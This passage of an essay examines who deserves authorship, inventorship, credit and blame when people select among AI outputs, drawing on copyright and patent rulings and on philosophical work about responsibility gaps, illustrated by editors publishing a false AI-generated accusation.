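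Later Chinese rulings have therefore demanded more evidence. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She couldn't reproduce the original process, and the judges found that her changes to the prompts didn't show enough personal contribution. In another case the Beijing Internet Court publicised that September, the claimant had no record of making an image of a cat-themed pendant and offered a reconstruction instead. The court held that this didn't prove creative effort. Allen won't disclose his prompts, so he might have trouble proving authorship in China too.

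Japan's official 2024 guidelines list four factors relevant to authorship: the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the choice among outputs, and any later changes by a person. The guidelines add that neither a large number of attempts nor a simple choice among outputs is enough by itself. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position, and protects a person's changes to AI output and creative arrangements of it.

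British law instead gives fifty years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author. The 1988 statute treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. At the news desk, that could be the editor who typed the request, the site that configured the system or perhaps the developer. Picking the best result might not make someone the author.

### A chemist and 1,000 molecules

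To be named as the inventor on a patent, a person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. The old guidance used a test for joint inventors to decide whether the human's contribution was significant enough. The new guidance treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the joint-inventor test only when several people worked together. An appeals court held in 2022, in another of Thaler's cases, that software can't be an inventor, so an AI-assisted invention needs a person who conceived it.

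Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that might block a protein involved in a disease. It proposes 1,000, and she recognises one as useful. To conceive a new compound, an inventor must have its structure in mind and know a way to make it. The chemist meets both conditions once she has read the structure and worked out how to make the molecule. But it is unclear whether she formed the idea herself or only learned it from the system's output. If a human colleague had given her the structure, the colleague would normally be the compound's inventor.

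A discoverer can qualify as an inventor under patent law more easily than as an author under copyright law. The Patent Act defines an inventor as someone who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and courts accept accidental inventions if somebody recognised what they had. If AI is laboratory equipment, an unexpected molecule on the AI's list resembles an unexpected residue in a flask. The comparison is imperfect, because a chemist has to work out what the residue is, while the list supplies the molecule's structure.

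In its 2024 guidance, the patent office warned that merely recognising an AI output as an invention doesn't necessarily make someone an inventor, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to others in the field. It later withdrew the entire guidance but didn't adopt the opposite rule.

The chemist's claim is weak if she simply took the molecule the software ranked first. Testing it may not help her much. In a 1994 case about the drug AZT, a court held that government scientists who had confirmed its activity against HIV weren't joint inventors of its use as a treatment, because a company's scientists had already conceived that use. Her claim is much stronger if she altered the molecule. It is also stronger if she realised that the molecule could treat a disease nobody had asked the system about. She would then have conceived the new use herself, and could seek a patent on it even if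 she couldn't patent the molecule.

The guidance doesn't bind courts, and patent examiners normally accept the inventors an applicant names. A serious challenge might come only years later, if a company accused of copying the drug argued that the chemist hadn't invented it.

### Blame without matching credit

A person who has no copyright or patent may still deserve praise, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people deserve praise less readily than blame. Credit for a good text usually depends on the writer's skill and effort, they reason, and the AI may have done most of the work that would have required them. But a person can deserve blame for using the system to mislead people or for failing to check what it wrote, however little she did to produce the text.

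Choosing well can deserve credit even if it earns no authorship. A picture editor who finds the best frame among 3,000 has done something difficult, and so has a film editor who builds a scene from dozens of takes. People praise both for their judgement, though neither made the original material. Allen could likewise deserve credit for his judgement even if the Copyright Office is right that he didn't author the image.

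Whether a choice is an achievement depends partly on how likely a good result was without it. If 90% of AI-written briefs are accurate before anyone checks them, even perfect checking can raise that rate by only ten percentage points. An accurate brief is therefore weak evidence that the person who chose it was skilled, though an inaccurate one may show that they didn't check.

The asymmetry is reversed for the chemist, who can earn more credit than blame. If only one of the 1,000 molecules works, testing 20 at random would find it 2% of the time. If she can choose 20 that include it half the time, she is 25 times as likely to succeed as someone choosing at random, and she deserves real credit when she does. If she misses it, few people would blame her, since almost anyone else would have missed it too.

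Porsdam Mann and colleagues are probably right about routine writing, where most drafts are acceptable and the main risk is a rare mistake. Their argument is weaker when most candidates are useless, as when a chemist searches a long list for a molecule that works. Better software can make the second case more like the first. If a new ranker reliably put the working molecule at the top of the list, the chemist would deserve little credit for choosing it and more blame for passing over it.

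People also seem to treat credit and blame differently. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about someone who used AI to produce a helpful or harmful text. Participants generally gave the writer more credit for a helpful text if the AI had learned from the writer's own earlier work than if it was a standard model, apparently because that work had shaped the output. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China.

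Someone who wants credit for choosing well needs evidence of what she rejected and why, because one good result could be luck. An editor could keep the seven briefs she turned down, with a note on what was wrong with each. Those notes would also show whether she had read the brief she published, so a careless editor has a reason not to keep them.

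## Whether the selector deserves the blame

When a published brief turns out to accuse an innocent man of fraud, the case for blaming the editor who released it is short.

1. She could have rejected every brief on the shortlist.
2. She knew that the system makes mistakes.
3. She chose to release this brief.
4. Anyone who chooses to release a text that she knows may be false, and who could have held it back, is to blame if it harms somebody.

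The conclusion is that she is to blame for the harm to the man.

The last premise is too strong, because every editor knows that even a careful reporter's story might be wrong. It is more plausible if it covers only people who release a text without taking reasonable care. The argument then depends on what care this editor could have taken.

### Whether she could have refused

The editor could have deleted this brief, but that doesn't show she controlled whether the site accused an innocent man. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) discusses a similar case, in which an autonomous drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, although its commander had told it to engage only legitimate targets. By Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if it would follow from her order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur in any of them without the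 order.

An editor who publishes a brief without checking it has about a 10% chance of publishing a false claim. By this definition, she controls whether the site takes that risk, but not whether the claim is false. Himmelreich argues that control over a risk is enough to partly ground a commander's responsibility, as long as the commander also had an option without that risk.

Publishing nothing was such an option, so the first premise holds for a single brief. But she might lose her job if she refused every brief she couldn't check. Whether that excuses her depends on what she stood to lose compared with what the man stood to lose. An awkward conversation with her manager is minor compared with being called a fraudster. Dismissal is much more serious, though the excuse is weaker if she never asked for more time.

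### What she knew about the system

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines someone who uses software to decide whether an animal is a dog she can adopt or a wolf. Every wolf in the photos used to build the software stood in snow, so it classifies the background rather than the animal. The user knows the software's high advertised success rate but doesn't know that the software could misclassify a wolf on grass.

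An editor who knows that a tenth of briefs contain a false claim still doesn't know which ones, or what kinds of story the system gets wrong. If it tends to mix up people with similar names, a warning about that would help her far more than the 10% figure. The developer and the deployer are better placed than she is to discover such a pattern.

Babushkina doesn't think ignorance of this kind generally excuses users. She says that people who rely on AI remain free, unlike someone acting with a gun to their head, and can get relevant information. They may therefore be to blame for letting their own knowledge decay, unless somebody has deceived or forced them. That seems right for an editor who has the court file on her desk, but it is too harsh on an editor whose employer never gave her access to the file. She can't get the information, even though nobody has deceived or forced her.

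### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser questioned whether every selection is a choice. In their terms, a person chooses when she takes an option because she prefers it to the others. She picks when she has no reason to prefer any of them but would rather take one than none, as when a shopper takes one of several identical soup tins.

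Suppose all eight briefs accuse the same man in nearly the same words, and the editor publishes the third because her cursor is already on it. Her judgement doesn't explain why the third brief appeared instead of the fifth. But she had a reason for publishing an accusation instead of nothing, and that decision harmed the man.

Now suppose that only three of the eight briefs accuse him, and she takes one at random without reading any, which gives her a 3 in 8 chance of publishing the accusation. The briefs seemed interchangeable only because she hadn't looked at them. A nurse who grabs one of two similar bottles without reading the labels is negligent if the labels differ, though she does nothing wrong if she already knows that both contain saline.

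A person who picks without checking whether the options differ is negligent if they had good reason to check. The editor's pick shows how little trouble she took to avoid accusing the man, and he can fairly resent that, even though it doesn't show that she wanted to accuse him. A colleague who picked just as blindly but happened to take a harmless brief was equally careless, although nobody will complain about her.

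Ullmann-Margalit later argued in *Opting* that standard decision theory works mainly for medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. A shortlist can make a serious decision feel like a very small one. An editor shown eight versions of an accusation may ask which reads best, when she should first ask whether to make the accusation at all. The deployer could make her answer that question before showing her any versions.

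### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but people still blame him because he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacks control or knowledge can still be to blame because of an earlier decision that put her in that position. Blaming her is fair only if she controlled that decision and could have foreseen roughly where it would lead.

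Suppose the editor accepted a schedule that gives her 40 seconds per story, which is too short to check a court file. Perhaps she could have refused the schedule. Tracing supports blaming her if she volunteered for it to earn a bonus and knew which checks she would have to skip. It offers little support if her only alternative was unemployment. It is also hard to apply if the site cut her time from five minutes to 40 seconds in many small steps, because no step was clearly the one she should have refused.

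A selector can also be to blame because of a bad habit. Babushkina, following the philosopher F. H. Bradley, holds that people can be to blame for bad habits because they can change them. If the editor no longer opens court files even on quiet days, the reason may be habit rather than lack of time.

Tracing usually makes a stronger case against the manager who set the schedule. At 40 seconds per story, an editor releases 720 stories in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth contain a false claim, the site publishes 72 such stories per editor every day. Checking the court file takes four minutes, so the manager could have foreseen that editors wouldn't have time to do it, and tracing doesn't require the manager to have foreseen whom the site would accuse.

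Matthias wrote that human supervision of a machine can be impossible either in principle or for economic reasons. No editor can look inside a language model and find the source of a false accusation. Checking 720 stories, however, is possible but expensive, because at four minutes each it would take six editors instead of one. If a deployer says that supervision was economically impossible, somebody there decided not to pay for the other five editors and has to defend that decision.

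### When passing on bad output is excusable

de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, makes a related argument about office work. "Workslop" is AI output that looks adequate but lacks the substance a task needs. He thinks that sending it is wrong if it places a substantial burden on other people that the sender could reasonably have prevented and that wouldn't have arisen anyway. A worker can't justify saving herself thirty minutes by costing a colleague an hour.

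But he argues that the sender often doesn't deserve blame, even when sending the work was wrong. Tight deadlines, conflicting demands and orders to use AI reduce her control, while misleading instructions and a lack of expertise limit what she knows. Managers will often bear more responsibility, because they set the workload, decide what to reward and provide the training. They also can't easily claim they didn't know about a problem that has been visible for months.

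De Fine Licht cites a 2026 survey in which 52.5% of American desk workers said they had sent AI-generated work that they considered low-effort, low-quality or unhelpful. This weakens the excuse of ignorance, though some may have recognised the problem only later. People who felt less able to speak up at work sent more of it, but the survey can't show that fear was the cause. De Fine Licht concludes that it is unfair to judge a worker who couldn't safely object to a deadline by the same standard as one who could.

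De Fine Licht's point about delegation is less convincing. In experiments with die rolls, people were more willing to have a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of an explicit instruction. He suggests that giving a vague goal may reduce a worker's blame, because she endorsed the result less explicitly. But this hardly reduces an editor's blame, because she sees the finished text before she releases it. Someone who keeps her instructions vague so that she can deny responsibility for the result also seems more blameworthy for doing so.

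A false accusation also differs from a bad memo because the accused man never agreed to accept rough work, as colleagues can agree to accept rough drafts from one another. De Fine Licht accepts that serious harm to outsiders changes the judgment, and gives the example of a lawyer who can't justify filing unverified AI output just to meet a deadline. The editor may still have an excuse, but it has to be better than the one a colleague would need for a sloppy memo.

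He would rather change working conditions and train people than punish them, since punishment could make them more afraid to report problems. He reserves sanctions for high-stakes settings and for people who repeatedly and deliberately pass their work on to others. Publishing accusations of crime is high-stakes, so on his view a news site could discipline a careless editor, provided it had given her a realistic chance to be careful.

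### The dispute over responsibility gaps

If the editor, her manager and the developer all have good excuses, perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias worried about this possibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that he described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom people can fairly blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for the false accusation |
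| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The editor can't tell the man why the brief named him |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A municipality can't explain why its hiring software ranked an applicant last |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The manager thinks only about output, and the editor knows the risk but has no time to act on it |

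Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a law makes the site pay whether or not anybody was careless, the man gets compensation but may never get an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large bureaucracies and companies already produced harms for which no individual was clearly to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI makes it worse by adding participants and making the results harder to predict and explain.

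Other philosophers think there is no special gap to close. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard disagrees with both pessimists who would halt AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. Himmelreich's reply to Matthias is more specific: people do control the risk.

Matthias had anticipated an appeal to statistics. He wrote in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. Himmelreich has the better argument when somebody knows the risk and it is too high. People blame a driver for speeding through a village even though most such trips harm nobody, and a manager who accepts 72 false stories a day is similar. But Matthias's side can answer that some risks are reasonable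 to take. If everyone kept the risk as low as they could and an innocent man still suffered, their control over the risk doesn't make any of them blameworthy.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that result. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took proper care, and that society tolerates this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and no individual bore too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have agreed standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. They also warn that if more people have legitimate excuses, fewer have an incentive to prevent the next accident.

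Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option would wrong somebody, leaving the decision to a machine may spare a person a terrible burden. This argument hardly applies to the fraud brief, because holding it back for an hour would have wronged nobody.

By Himmelreich's definition, the editor's case contains a gap if nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. Suppose a clerk's mistake put the wrong man's name in the court file, and the system copied it. A human reporter who relied on the file wouldn't be to blame either, so this is an ordinary accident. Now suppose the system invented the accusation. A reporter who did that would be to blame, so there is a gap if everyone who built, installed and used the system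 took proper care.

De Fine Licht thinks that cases like the editor's don't create a gap in the strict sense, because identifiable people decide whether to use AI, how carefully to check the output and whether to pass it on. That is usually right, but only because at least one of those people has usually been careless. A person can approve the text without anyone having been careless.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

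*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or the problem of collective agency. For the false brief, that means either working out what the editor, the manager and the developer each did wrong, or treating the news site as a body that can itself be responsible.

Critics of shared responsibility object that it can leave nobody responsible. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, observes that many people contribute in different degrees to what an AI system does, and that it isn't clear how degrees of causal responsibility translate into moral responsibility. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to describe three excuses people make when responsibility means individual liability. They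 say that they didn't know enough, were working for somebody else, or were powerless within a larger system. The editor, her manager and an engineer at the developer could all make these excuses about the same brief.

Buddeberg responds by adding a forward-looking duty. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. On this view, a sub-editor who notices that false briefs keep appearing ought to report it, even though nobody would blame her for any of them. This shared duty doesn't replace anyone's individual duties.

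Buddeberg's conditions for a human reviewer overlap with the legal tests of human involvement, but she adds that the reviewer must have enough time to examine each proposal critically. A site that appoints a reviewer without meeting these conditions can't claim to have handed over responsibility, because the reviewer lacks the means to do the job.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose that the people involved in medical AI should voluntarily take some responsibility for errors, even if they aren't strictly to blame. A publisher could similarly promise to correct and answer for every false brief without first establishing who was to blame, and the man would get his correction sooner. But the promise is worth little if the publisher apologises each time and leaves the schedule unchanged.

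The objection that shared responsibility becomes nobody's is strong when people say only that "everyone" was responsible, but much weaker when they can say what each party should have done. The editor should have opened the court file, the manager should have given her four minutes to do it, and the developer should have warned customers that the system confuses people with similar names. Each can be fully to blame for their own omission, because moral blame, unlike the percentages a court assigns, doesn't have to add up to 100. If nobody can say what the developer should have done differently, there is no good reason to give it a share of the blame.

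### Three editors and one false brief

Suppose three editors at different news sites publish the same false brief about the same man. Anna has ten minutes and the court file open. Beth has 40 seconds to choose from a shortlist of eight briefs, and the file takes four minutes to open and search. Clara has ten minutes but no access to the file, and all eight briefs on her shortlist falsely accuse the man because the ranker removed every accurate version.

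| | Anna | Beth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she refuse to publish? | Yes, at no cost | Yes, but she may miss her target | Yes, at no cost |
| Could she discover the error? | Yes | Not in the time allowed | Not from anything she could open |
| Who is mainly to blame? | Anna | The manager who set the schedule | Whoever withheld the file |

Any of the three could have stopped the accusation by refusing to publish, so a purely causal measure wouldn't distinguish them.

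Anna is to blame because she could easily have found the error by reading the file and didn't. It doesn't excuse her that the briefs were nearly identical and she merely picked one. Her manager or the developer may have made mistakes too, but those mistakes didn't stop her from reading the file.

Beth's schedule excuses her for not discovering that the accusation was false, but not for overlooking that it was an accusation, which she could see in five seconds. If one story in thirty accuses somebody of a crime, she could hold all 24 such stories in her 720-story shift for a proper check and still release almost 97% of her quota. She deserves a substantial share of the blame if her manager would have tolerated that. But if the site dismisses editors who miss the target by 3%, most of the blame belongs to the people who set and enforce the target.

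Clara is the hardest to judge. She may have felt reassured because all eight briefs agreed, though eight more from the same system might have repeated the accusation. But she knew she was accusing a man of a crime without having seen any evidence, and she had time to ask for the court file, so she is somewhat to blame for not asking. More of the blame would shift away from her if the site had falsely told her that its software checked every name against court records. She would then fall under Babushkina's exception for people who have been deceived, and most careful editors in her place would have published the brief too.

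Even if Clara isn't to blame, she may still owe the man an explanation. Himmelreich points out that a person can be answerable for a harm, with a duty to explain her actions and perhaps apologise, without being blameworthy. Anna would have to admit that she never read the file in front of her. Beth and Clara could truthfully tell him about the 40 seconds and the missing file, and he would have good reason to demand an explanation from their managers.
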